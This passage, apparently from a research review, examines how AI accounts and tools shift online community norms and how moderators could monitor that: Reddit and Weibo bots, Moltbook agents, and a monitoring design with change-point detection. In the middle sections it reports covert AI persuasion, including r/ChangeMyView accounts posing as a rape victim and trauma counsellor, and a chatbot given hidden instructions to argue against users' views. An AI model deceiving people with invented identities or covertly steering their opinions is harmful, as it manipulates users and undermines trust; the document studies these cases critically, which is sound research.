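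However, opinions on different topics don't change independently. A forum that gained liberal members would probably become more favourable to feminism, gun control and action on climate change, which would match three predictions even if the tool had no influence. Predictions that don't follow the usual political divisions are more informative. If a forum used Gemma, its posts should become more favourable to feminism but less favourable to atheism, and few other causes would produce both changes. Posts should also shift most on the topics where the audit found the largest bias.

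Researchers can also test what is causing a drift when the tool changes. If X deleted the guideline about mainstream narratives, any pro-life drift caused by Grok's explanations should slow or stop, while drift with another cause would continue. Researchers would need to repeat the audit after every such change, because the old prediction may no longer apply.

A forum's average score can move in the predicted direction without any change in its members' views, because the edited posts are part of the forum's text. If members pass 30% of their posts through a tool that adds 0.05 to each score, this composition effect raises the average by 0.015 even if nobody has been persuaded. Evidence that members have changed would have to come from people who don't use the tool, from votes, or from private questions about what members believe. Asking members whether the tool has influenced them is not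 enough. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 278 people, who often underestimated how much AI summaries of product reviews had swayed them.

The audit and the monitoring can also be wrong in the same way. If the scoring program counts cheerfulness as support, the audit will predict growing support, and the monitoring will appear to confirm this even if members have only become more cheerful. Having people score a sample of posts at both stages would reveal the error.

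Language models also learn from what people write, so a model may favour a view that was already gaining ground. The forum would then have moved in the predicted direction even without the tool, and measuring how far would require comparing it with similar forums that don't use the tool. Finally, members may react against a tool they notice, as some podcast speakers seem to have done with "delve". A test for movement only in the predicted direction would count that reaction as no influence.

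## Bots that announce themselves on Reddit and Weibo: changes in who answers whom

A bot with its own account can change a community by changing who talks to whom, even if it doesn't alter anyone's wording or opinions. If the repair forum's AI account answers every beginner within a minute, regulars may stop answering, and beginners may get to know the AI instead of the regulars. This matters because members learn norms from one another's replies and defend them by objecting when somebody breaks them.

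Changes in who answers whom are easiest to study with a disclosed bot, an account labelled as automated, because researchers can exclude its comments and look at what the people around it did.

### What a comment count hides

To see who answers whom, researchers map a reply network, in which every account is a point and every reply is an arrow from its author to the person it answers. Here are some invented weekly totals for the repair forum:

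| Replies | Before the AI account | After |
|---|---|---|
| From a person to a person | 1,000 | 850 |
| From a person to the AI | 0 | 150 |
| From the AI to a person | 0 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,300 |

Total comments rise by 30%, and people write as many as before, so the forum looks healthy. But replies between people fall by 15%, and their share of all replies drops from 100% to 65%. The share alone would exaggerate the change, because the AI's 300 comments would have cut it to 77% even if people had kept replying to each other as often as before (a composition effect). A monitor therefore needs to track the number of replies between people as well as their share.

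Reciprocity is the share of pairs in contact who have each answered the other. Thread depth is the number of replies it takes to get from the original post to a comment, counting the comment itself. Suppose Ana posts a question, Ben answers Ana, Carla answers Ben and Dev answers Carla. The thread is three replies deep, but no two people have answered each other. If Ana and Ben had written all three replies by taking turns, the thread would be just as deep, and they would have answered each other.

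A bot's own comments also make threads deeper. Deleting them from the data leaves the human replies to them without a parent comment. A researcher could instead measure the longest run of consecutive comments by people.

### Fewer exchanges on Reddit, busier posts on Weibo

Reddit had many bots long before ChatGPT. Terry College of Business' *More chatter and less connection* describes a 2024 study in MIS Quarterly that mapped replies between people in subreddits where bot activity grew between 2005 and 2019. The study covered almost 70 million posts. Some of the bots were "reflexive", which means they replied automatically to certain posts. WikiTextBot, for example, replied to Wikipedia links with a summary of the page. As reflexive bots became more active, people interacted with a wider range of others but had fewer back-and-forth discussions.

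*The Effect of Bots on Human Interaction in Online Communities* (Safadi, Lalor and Berente, 2021), an earlier conference version of the study, reported that reflexive bots increased the depth of discourse. As Ana's thread shows, discussions could get deeper while fewer pairs of people answered each other, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the later one. The researchers may also have changed their measures between the two versions.

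The study also covered "supervisory" bots, which enforce a subreddit's rules by, for example, deleting posts. Where these bots were scarce, key members coordinated with one another and the wider community to establish and enforce norms. As the bots took over enforcement, those members became less central to the network. A forum could therefore keep the same rules and level of compliance while fewer members helped enforce them.

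Growth could explain part of these results. Two people who meet in a subreddit of a million members are less likely to meet again than two people in a subreddit of a thousand, and a growing subreddit probably attracts more bots too. The bots followed fixed rules, so the study is only indirect evidence about language models that can hold a conversation.

CommentRobot, a language-model bot on the Chinese platform Weibo, replies to what it detects in a post, so a selfie might receive a compliment, according to Global Voices' *Weibo introduces an AI ‘Comment Robot’ to boost engagement* (2024). People can also tag the bot for a comment, but in January 2024 it answered only about 40% of the posts that tagged it. Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov compared the answered posts with the unanswered ones in *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?* (2025). Posts with a bot comment received 23% more comments and 11% more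 likes, according to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025).

The bot did not choose posts at random; for instance, it answered simple requests for a comment far more often than questions. Comparisons of answered and unanswered posts by the same person still showed a clear rise in comments. The researchers also used surges in requests to estimate the effect, because a surge lowers a post's chance of an answer for reasons unrelated to its content. This analysis also found a positive effect, but some versions imply that a bot comment multiplied the number of comments more than tenfold, which is hard to believe beside an estimate of 23%. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

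People who joined in after the bot often responded to other people rather than to the bot. CommentRobot may therefore have increased exchange between people on the posts it answered, unlike the reflexive bots on Reddit. But people have limited time. If they commented on answered posts instead of other posts, exchange between people across Weibo might not have risen, even though a comparison of posts would show a gain. Some of the extra comments may not have been friendly. Global Voices reports that users set up an account called "Victims of Robot" to collect the bot's inappropriate comments.

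*Does Social Bot Help Socialize?* reports that authors who received a bot comment did not post more overall but did write more posts related to the bot. If their total stayed the same, some of these posts must have replaced posts about other things. A count of posts per member would not show this, so a monitor should also count the posts members address to the bot.

Gao and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 348 Weibo users saw posts with no comment, a human comment or a bot comment. Gies College of Business' *Platforms launch chatbots to help users ‘socialize’, but do they work?* (2025) reports that people were more inclined to engage when a post had a comment, and that it made no significant difference whether a person or the bot had written it. Participants rated how likely they would be to like or comment, which is weaker evidence than what people do on the real site. The result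 suggests that a label alone doesn't necessarily stop a bot from drawing people into a discussion.

### An award with a one-line message

A bot can also reward people for what they have already written. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such rewards change what people do next. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they selected 2,442 recent posts and comments by relatively inexperienced users in 12 subreddits for general advice and information, including r/science. They randomly assigned these contributions to nine conditions, with 263 to 275 in each.

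In eight of the nine conditions, an account that looked either human or automated gave the author a Reddit award worth a dollar, with a short message. The message praised the author's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said the author had won a lottery. In the ninth condition, the researchers did nothing.

None of the awards significantly increased how much people wrote over the next 12 hours. Lottery awards from the bot seemed to backfire, as recipients made fewer contributions (*p* = 0.027), wrote fewer words in total (*p* = 0.009) and used a less positive tone (*p* = 0.037) than people who received nothing.

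These *p*-values are uncorrected, although Oda and colleagues had planned to adjust them for the number of tests. Their method, Holm–Bonferroni, compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. Even if the correction covered only the eight word-count comparisons with the untreated group, the smallest *p*-value would have to be below 0.00625, and the result for total words would fail. The drop in the number of contributions adds little evidence, since people who post less usually write fewer words. This experiment does not establish the backfire effect, though it is a reasonable idea to test in another.

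The award did start some conversations. Recipients were more likely to send a private reply to the apparent person than to the bot, usually to say thank you. They also replied to the apparent person less often when the message mentioned a lottery than when it praised their logic, so at least some of them had read it. In fact the same program ran both kinds of account, which makes the "human" ones covert accounts. People responded differently only because of how the accounts presented themselves. (Whether a label also makes a bot's influence acceptable is a moral question.)

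The lack of an effect on activity does not show that conversational AI accounts are harmless. Each person received only one award, while an AI account may answer the same member every week for a year. Only the recipient could see the message and who had sent it. Other members saw just a badge, so they could not learn what the bot rewarded, and the bot wrote no public comments for them to imitate. Oda and colleagues had considered adding comments by GPT-4 but dropped the idea because its comments were generic and repetitive.

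The experiment could also have missed a small effect. With about 270 contributions per condition, it had an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of roughly 0.24, and the effect of diffuse influence may well be a fifth of that size. Many recipients may not have noticed the award, particularly as Reddit changed its award notifications halfway through. Oda and colleagues also mention that anonymous awards did increase activity on Reddit in an earlier experiment, which had a sample three times as large per condition. Awards may have lost their value since Reddit scrapped its old system in 2023 and brought in a more commercial one.

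### Challenged authors who don't come back

Members work out norms most visibly when they disagree. Somebody objects to a comment, its author defends or corrects it, and everyone else sees what the community expects. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. It compared five Moltbook communities with five subreddits on similar topics, using Reddit comments from before ChatGPT's release.

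The researchers defined a challenge as a reply that contests a comment's correctness, evidence, meaning or appropriateness. They searched for phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong", then checked whether the challenged author posted anywhere in the replies below. The table gives averages over the five communities on each site.

| Measure | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that answer another comment, not the post | 66.3% | 6.4% |
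| Challenges that received any reply | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| Challenges after which the author returned | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| Challenges that led to a longer exchange | 38.5% | 0.09% |

The phrase search was much less accurate on Moltbook. A language model that checked the results classified 66% of the Reddit challenges as genuine, but only 22% of those on Moltbook. Assuming that authors returned only after genuine challenges, dividing the return rates by these shares gives about 62% for Reddit and 5% for Moltbook, which is still a large gap. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, because they report that no challenge in Moltbook's community about AI received a reply, yet 1.1% of challenged authors there returned. Both numbers are so close to zero that this hardly affects the comparison.

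Most of the difference arises because Moltbook has little back-and-forth in general. Within Reddit, authors returned only 6.1 percentage points more often after a challenge than after an ordinary reply at a similar depth in the same thread. Anyone using return rates to study an account should therefore also check how often the account returns when nobody has challenged it.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite, that Moltbook's agents actively enforce their communities' norms. In February 2026, automated posts for trading a token called mbc-20 flooded the site, making up 96% of all posts on one day. The researchers found 886 posts discussing the flood in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency and classified 305 as complaints, including one that there were "zero actual conversations".

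Both findings can be true because an agent can complain in a single new post without anyone answering. A challenge can lead to a correction only if the challenged agent notices it and comes back. Agents rarely did that in Feng and colleagues' data, where the reciprocity rate was only 2.9%. Complaints about token posts were also rare, at roughly one for every 2,000 such posts. A monitor that counted objections could indicate that a community was defending its norms even if nobody responded to the objections.

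People may be behind some of the complaints. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that only a minority of Moltbook's active agents are genuinely autonomous. Owners also write the instructions that shape their agents' behavior.

### Would the same pattern expose an AI account elsewhere?

An account that posts constantly but never returns to the discussion when challenged would be unusual on a human forum. Goyal and colleagues found that the busiest agent in five Moltbook communities wrote 4,219 posts and comments in two weeks, while the busiest person in the matching subreddits wrote 216.

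But failing to return is common among people too. If everyone returned after 40.9% of challenges, a person challenged five times would have a 7% chance of never returning, or about 36 people among 500 regulars. After 20 challenges, the chance would be about one in 37,000, although the real chance would be higher because some people habitually ignore criticism. The measure is therefore useful only for accounts that have faced many challenges, and even then only as a reason to look more closely.

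Software changes can also remove the pattern. Zhang and colleagues gave four language models the same challenges under different conditions, producing 48,000 responses. When GPT-5.4 could see the challenge, 40.9% of its responses contained a sign of repair, such as a clarification or concession. The figure was 7.8% when it saw no text from the challenger, and 7.3% when it saw a comment of the same length on a related topic that did not challenge it. Much of Moltbook's silence therefore probably comes from how the site presents replies to the agents. Weibo made a similar change to CommentRobot on 14 March 2024, after the period covered by Gao and colleagues' main analysis, by letting it answer when an author replied to its comment.

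An AI account that does see replies to it might return more reliably than any person, so an unusually high return rate could be as revealing as a low one. For the repair forum's norms, though, the members' behaviour matters more. A monitor could track how often members challenge one another and how often they return after being challenged by another person. If both rates fell after the AI account arrived, and by more than in similar forums without one, members would be losing the habit of correcting each other, even if the total number of comments had risen.

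## Covert persuasion: r/ChangeMyView accounts and an eight-week chatbot experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView without telling its members, its moderators or Reddit. The accounts posed as people and changed posters' minds several times as often as human commenters did. The experiment is the best-known case of covert AI persuasion in an online community, but the researchers counted how often individual posters conceded and did not study whether the community had changed.

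### Arguments from invented people

A person who posts an opinion on r/ChangeMyView can award a delta (∆) to a comment that persuades them. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, compares three kinds of AI reply. The first drew only on the post. The second also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from their posting history. The third came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. A program randomly chose which kind of reply each post received, and a researcher checked every reply for harmful content.

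Many replies described experiences that no program could have had. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators' announcement to members about the experiment, gives examples of accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

| Comments | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, using only the post | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
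| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, trained on past winning comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| People | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Personalisation made little or no difference that the experiment could detect. The model trained on the subreddit's own successful comments did worst, so imitating the community apparently didn't help. (The other two kinds of reply came from a mix of models, which could also explain the gap.)

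The comparison with people is less secure because the researchers randomised only which kind of AI reply a post received. They adjusted for how soon a comment appeared, since early comments may have an advantage, and found the same pattern. They also compared the AI with individual members who commented often, and the personalised replies did better than 98% of "experts", members who had already earned at least 30 deltas. Some of that success may have come from invented life stories, which honest commenters can't use.

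Deleted posts are a bigger concern. The accounts had commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped those since deleted, leaving 478. Posters who delete a post or ignore the replies are probably less likely to award deltas, so leaving them out would raise the AI's success rate. The draft doesn't say whether the human figure also excludes them. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program* also criticises the study for not controlling for deleted posts or for other bots.

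### What a delta records

A delta records that one person found a comment persuasive at the time, and it can mark a small concession. In an example from the draft, a poster argues that teachers of shortage subjects should earn more, then awards a delta with thanks for factors they had "previously ignored". The poster does not say they have given up the original view.

Deltas also don't measure change in the community's overall opinion. The subreddit's rules require every direct reply to challenge the post, so the accounts argued against whatever each poster believed. If 100 people posted in favour of a wealth tax and 100 against it, and 15 on each side changed their minds, the accounts would have won 30 deltas without changing the balance of opinion.

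Norms on r/ChangeMyView concern how people argue, such as whether they cite evidence, stay civil and admit when they are wrong. An account could win a hundred deltas without affecting these norms, while one that wins none could still give members the impression that a dramatic personal story is the usual way to make a point.

The draft's one figure about the community is the rate at which human commenters won deltas, which did not differ significantly between the experiment and the year before (*p* = 0.10). This gives no clear sign that members became more or less willing to concede. It is weak evidence either way, because the researchers calculated the rate to check their human baseline and did not compare it with the rate on a similar forum.

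### Complaints, legal demands and an unpublished paper

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it ended. The moderators responded with an ethics complaint and announced the experiment to members on 26 April 2025. The subreddit bans undisclosed AI, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. They also said the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" approved by the university's ethics commission to personalised ones without consulting the commission.

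According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It also called the risks minimal and the findings important, and said it had no power to block publication. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing legal demands.

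Within days of the announcement, the researchers decided not to publish. The university said the decision was voluntary, and the researchers gave no detailed public explanation. The moderators had asked them not to publish, arguing that publication would encourage others to experiment on communities without permission. The paper existed only as a draft, so no journal had to retract it.

The researchers maintained that they could not have asked for consent. In a statement quoted by Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, they argued that experiments with consent can't show how people behave when they are unaware of attempts to persuade them. (Whether secrecy alone makes an influence manipulative is a separate question.)

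### How many accounts and comments were there?

Reports of the experiment give different totals, mostly because they count different things. The researchers started 34 accounts. Within two weeks, Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, so they could still read the subreddit but other members could not see their posts. The moderators listed only the other 13, which stayed active.

The Decoder reports that the accounts wrote 1,783 comments and won 137 deltas. After the announcement, Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses that archive.

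| Source | Total | What it probably covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Can AI Change Your View?* | 1,061 posts | Posts answered by the time of the draft, when the experiment was still running |
| Ho, citing the moderators | About 1,700 comments | The whole experiment, rounded |
| The Decoder | 1,783 comments | The whole experiment |
| Jaidka and Ahmed | 1,532 comments by 33 accounts | Comments that survived in the archive |

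The archive covers 1,515 threads in five subreddits, so the accounts rarely commented twice in the same thread. It must include some of the shadow-banned accounts, because only 13 accounts were still active at the end. The 34th account may have left no comments in the archive.

Ho reports that the 13 accounts averaged 10 to 15 posts a day, which must be their combined output. Over four months, that rate comes to 1,200 to 1,800 comments. If each account had posted ten times a day, the total would have been more than 15,000.

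These totals also give a rough check on the success rate. The 137 deltas are 7.7% of the 1,783 comments, about half the average rate the draft reports for 478 posts. That is still nearly three times the human rate, even though the total includes comments on deleted posts and probably some that nobody could see. The AI accounts therefore probably did win deltas more often than people, but the draft's estimate of "three to six times" as often may be too high.

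The subreddit averaged about 7,000 posts a day, so the accounts wrote around 0.2% of them. That is far below the shares that failed to overturn a convention in the naming game. An experiment this small was unlikely to shift the habits of the whole subreddit, however persuasive its comments were.

The researchers say that no member voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. Reddit's own systems did shadow-ban accounts, at least at first, but they may have been reacting to how the new accounts behaved rather than to their writing. Reddit told Research Live that it had since improved its automated detection (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

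### How the accounts argued

To find out how the accounts argued, Jaidka and Ahmed had a Llama model label each archived comment.

| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagrees with or corrects the other person | 93.3% |
| Cites an outside source, such as a law or a study | 74.8% |
| Concedes or partly agrees | 72.6% |
| Targets or adopts a social identity | 67.2% |
| Claims authority from personal experience | 64.7% |
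| Appeals to the forum's own norms or procedures | 0.1% |

The identity figure combines two behaviours. The account claimed an identity, such as being a lawyer or an immigrant, in 42.9% of comments, and referred to an identity it attributed to the other person in 46.1%. The second figure is probably too high. In the paper's examples, the model counted one comment because it mentioned teenagers and another because it mentioned American tourists, but both groups seem to have been just part of the subject. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 identity labels and found no systematic errors, but they seem to have accepted mentions like these as identity references.

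They conclude that the accounts argued very differently from people. In earlier studies of the subreddit, most human comments made no claim to authority, and those that did relied more on personal experience than on outside sources. People also agreed about as often as they disagreed.

Some of the contrast may have other causes. Direct replies have to challenge the post, so the rules themselves produce a high rate of disagreement. The accounts' comments were also long, with a median of 226 words, and a longer comment has more room for every kind of claim. If each 50 words had a 20% chance of mentioning personal experience, a 226-word comment would have a 64% chance. Jaidka and Ahmed say that a comparison with human comments from the same threads is still needed. Ideally, it would also match the comments by length.

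Only two of the 1,532 comments appealed to the forum's norms, the lowest figure in the table, so the accounts almost never told members how they ought to argue. If they influenced the subreddit's norms at all, they did it by example, making personal testimony and outside sources look more common. A moderator watching for accounts that lobby for new rules would have seen nothing unusual.

### Questions the archive could still answer

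The archive shows where and when an AI account replied, so researchers could study what members did next. They could test whether people who received an AI reply went on to cite more sources or tell more personal stories in threads where no AI account took part, and whether the other commenters in those threads did too. No published study appears to have tested either possibility. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed only the accounts' own comments.

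The hard part would be finding a fair comparison group, because the accounts answered only posts that didn't depend on recent news. The shadow bans might provide one, since the researchers' program chose posts for shadow-banned accounts in the usual way, but the posters could not see the replies. Comparing these posters with those who got a visible reply would come close to a randomised trial. The researchers or Reddit would have to supply the date of each ban, and because the bans came within the first two weeks, there may be too few hidden replies to detect anything but a large effect.

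The archive does not record the type of each AI reply. With those labels, researchers could use the original random assignment to test, for example, whether people who received personalised replies behaved differently months later from people who received other AI replies. This comparison would not show the effect of receiving an AI reply rather than none, because everyone in it received one.

The announcement can be studied separately because its date, 26 April 2025, is known. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, who asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. An interrupted time series could test whether members began to accuse one another of using AI more often, or to award fewer deltas, after the announcement. Any such change would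 be an effect of learning about the accounts and would not show what the accounts had done while they were secret.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

People on r/ChangeMyView ask to be persuaded, and every comment there is about the opinion they posted. Elsewhere, covert persuasion would usually have to happen during conversations about something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this kind of persuasion with 3,160 registered voters from three US states.

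The researchers built their own chatbot service, which participants used for everyday tasks for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, from August to September 2026, a randomly chosen group of 1,422 used a version with hidden instructions. Whenever it fit naturally into a conversation, the chatbot added a sentence or two against the participant's view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The others used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, the researchers assigned 632 of them to a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

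Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The main reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Only a third of the group had encountered it in the first five weeks, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but the final figures were still low. Over the eight weeks, the chatbot argued its assigned side in an average of about 1.2 conversations per person, and those arguments were short.

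The rarity of covert arguments explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did meet such an argument was 0.068, less than a fifth of the open conversation's 0.36. The covert arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words against 212. The timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards, while many people in the covert group had last discussed the subject weeks before. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was about 0.10, but this comparison is only suggestive because the researchers did not assign people to that group at random. They cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

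Some participants noticed the covert persuasion. The covert group rated the chatbot 0.13 standard deviations higher than the control group did for "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 higher for bias, and they were less willing to recommend it. These effects are more than three times as large as the change in their opinions, so asking users whether a chatbot seems to be trying to persuade them might reveal covert persuasion sooner than tracking their views. This would be less useful on r/ChangeMyView, where everyone is supposed to be trying to persuade.

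Unlike the members of r/ChangeMyView, these participants had agreed to take part and knew they might encounter persuasive material. They didn't know the topic or which group they were in. The warning may have made them more guarded, but the design shows that researchers can study covert persuasion with consent.

### The smallest effect the experiment could detect

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size. It depends on the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance if researchers repeated the study. In this experiment the standard error was 0.018.

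By the usual 5% test, an estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all repeats would give a lower estimate and miss it. To be detected in 80% of repeats, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

smallest reliably detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.018 = 2.8 × 0.018 ≈ 0.05.

The reported effect of 0.034 is below this threshold. If the true effect is that size, a repeat of the experiment would have only about an even chance of detecting it with the usual test. Velez and colleagues had planned to test for movement in one direction only, which lowers the threshold to about 0.045 and makes the result significant (*p* = 0.025). The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.069, so the experiment can't establish that covert persuasion had any effect, but it makes an effect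 above 0.07 unlikely. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 would have required about 5,600 respondents instead of 2,566.

The same limit applies to the weekly surveys, which found no sign that the effect was growing. Their standard errors were 0.017 to 0.020, so they would probably have missed a gradual rise from zero to 0.034.

The experiment would have been much less sensitive without earlier measurements. Comparing only the final answers of two groups this size would give a standard error of nearly 0.04. Velez and colleagues roughly halved that error by adjusting for each participant's answers to up to six earlier surveys, about the same reduction as quadrupling the sample would give.

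### From a private chatbot to a public forum

How far this result applies to a forum over several years depends partly on whether small effects last. Suppose each week of exposure moves opinions by *a*, and a share *k* of the accumulated effect survives from one week to the next. After *n* weeks the total is

a × (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k).

Several values of *k* fit the result after eight weeks, but they lead to very different totals after a year.

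| Share surviving each week | Effect after 8 weeks | Effect after 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 85% | 0.034 | 0.047 |
| 100% (simple addition) | 0.034 | 0.22 |

A pilot by the same researchers suggests that the middle row is the most realistic. Participants discussed social media with a chatbot that either secretly argued it was good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The difference in attitudes between the two groups was 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 at the end of September, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions. It shrank by roughly 15% a week. If the effect on opinions about basic income fades as quickly, a year of the same treatment would have little more effect than two months.

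This calculation assumes that people don't influence each other, which is reasonable for users of a private chatbot but not for members of a forum. Nobody else saw what the chatbot told a participant, so it could not change what people thought others were doing or expected of them. On a forum, members who pick up a habit from an AI account can pass it on to others, which could slow the fading or even reverse it, as in the naming game.

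The chatbot could argue about basic income only when the conversation came near the subject, but an AI account on the repair forum can be polite, cautious or long-winded in every reply. The experiment is therefore better evidence about accounts that promote a particular policy than about accounts that change how members talk to one another. It may even overstate the danger from accounts that promote a policy, because the researchers chose a subject on which few people have firm views and paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week.

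Detecting such an effect on a forum would also require knowing which way each person was being pushed. The chatbot argued against basic income with 903 people and for it with 519. Even if all of them had moved by 0.034 in the direction it argued, the group's average would have shifted by only 0.009, because most of the changes would have cancelled out. The r/ChangeMyView accounts argued against whatever each poster believed, so their effect would be just as hard to detect from average opinion.

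A single forum is also too small to reveal an effect of this size. If a researcher compared 500 regulars on the repair forum with 500 on a similar forum, the smallest reliably detectable difference would be about 0.18 standard deviations. Earlier measurements of the same people might reduce it to 0.09, which is still more than twice the effect Velez and colleagues reported.

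## Combining the measures to monitor one community

A monitor could detect larger changes on a forum of 500 regulars, but each measure from the nine cases can miss some of them or raise a false alarm. The monitor therefore needs several measures with different weaknesses.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | Data needed | What most often misleads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy and embedding distance | Drift in wording or subject | Whether members approve | Dated posts with authors | News events, and AI text left in the sample |
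| Approval curve from votes | Which tone readers reward | Members who don't vote | Comments with scores | Votes by outsiders and bots |
| Rule-breaking | Compliance with written rules | Attitudes | All comments, including removed ones | Changes in enforcement |
| Adoption by individuals | Whether a habit spreads between people | Private preferences | Each member's posts in order | Members who try a habit and drop it |
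| AI-text share | Roughly how much text is AI-written | Short or edited AI text | An archive from before ChatGPT | False alarms |
| Tracer words | Vocabulary passing from AI to people | Changes in values | Millions of words by people | Pasted text, and trends already under way |
| Audit of the AI | The likely direction of influence | Whether anyone is influenced | The actual model and its instructions | Errors in the scoring program |
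| Reply network | Who answers and corrects whom | What members think | Reply links between accounts | Growth of the forum |
| Private survey | What members approve of and expect | Small shifts | Willing members | Who chooses to answer |

No published study appears to have used all of these measures on one community. The design below, for a home-repair forum about to admit a disclosed AI account, combines methods that researchers have mostly used separately, and it has not been tested.

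### Before the AI account arrives

The moderators start by saving at least two years of posts, scores, removals and reply links, which show how much the forum normally varies. They also survey members, because nobody can reconstruct private opinions later. This baseline should stay fixed. If the monitor compared each year only with the year before, a drift of 0.2 standard deviations a year would never look unusual, although it would add up to one standard deviation in five years.

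Next, the moderators audit the AI's answers to archived questions and write down the direction of change they expect. They might predict that members will write fewer blunt replies, upvote polite ones more and answer fewer beginners. These become the three main measures, and the moderators treat any other change as exploratory. *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online* (2020) makes the same distinction. It searched freely for changes in trend, and separately tested whether trends differed before and after two organised groups appeared, but it still could not establish cause.

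The third step is to guard against turnover effects by recruiting a fixed panel of, say, 200 people who have posted regularly for at least two years. Because veterans may be slow to change, as on the beer-review sites, the monitor should also follow groups of newcomers. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of research on language and society, describes a breast cancer forum where long-time members wrote very informally and used the forum's own jargon. The monitor should therefore compare newcomers to the repair forum with earlier newcomers at the same stage, not with the panel.

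### While the AI account is active, and after

Each month, the monitor measures the panel's language, the forum's votes and the replies between people, leaving out the AI's own text. Park and colleagues suggest that moderators could use their approval curves to follow norm shifts in real time. Quarterly curves are more realistic for a forum this small, because retraining the vote predictor requires enough new votes.

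The measures are most useful together. If members' wording moves as predicted but their votes and private answers don't, they have probably copied a style without coming to prefer it. In the tangram experiment by Chen and colleagues, tracking only agreement would have shown little difference between the group with three AI agents, where people led, and the group with 18, where the agents led.

Twice a year, the moderators ask a random half of the panel which replies they like and which they think others like. They then compare that half's later posts with the other half's to see whether the questions changed anyone's behaviour.

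The survey has to include people who leave. Suppose 300 of the 500 regulars like the AI account. If 80 regulars then quit, 72 of whom dislike it, approval among those who remain rises from 60% to about 70% (292 of 420), even though nobody has changed their mind. When members join the panel, they could agree to answer a short questionnaire if they ever stop posting.

The monitor takes the same measurements on several similar forums for comparison. The moderators should choose these forums before the AI arrives, avoid ones that share many members with their own, and check whether any of the comparison forums later allows an AI account to join.

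After a year or more, the moderators withdraw the account for three months. If the AI's influence faded by 15% a week, as in the pilot for the eight-week chatbot experiment, 14% of it would be left after 12 weeks. If much more than that remained, members might be keeping the habit going themselves. Other chatbots could also be sustaining it, so the comparison forums are still needed.

### Finding when a measure changed

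Change-point detection estimates whether and when a series of measurements began to behave differently. A simple version raises an alarm when one month falls outside set limits, but it ignores evidence from earlier months. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe an alternative called CuSum, short for cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations. To look for a fall of one standard deviation, the monitor updates a running total each month:

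new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + z − 0.5)

Here z is how many standard deviations the month's figure is below the baseline. z − 0.5 is the logarithm of how many times more probable that figure would be after such a fall than before it.

Suppose members' toxicity averaged 0.200 before the AI arrived, with a monthly standard deviation of 0.005. The averages for the next seven months are 0.196, 0.197, 0.193, 0.198, 0.194, 0.195 and 0.194. No month is more than 1.4 standard deviations below the baseline. But if we take each month's drop in standard deviations, subtract 0.5, and add the result to a running total, the total is 0.3, 0.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.9, 2.4 and 3.1 over the seven months.

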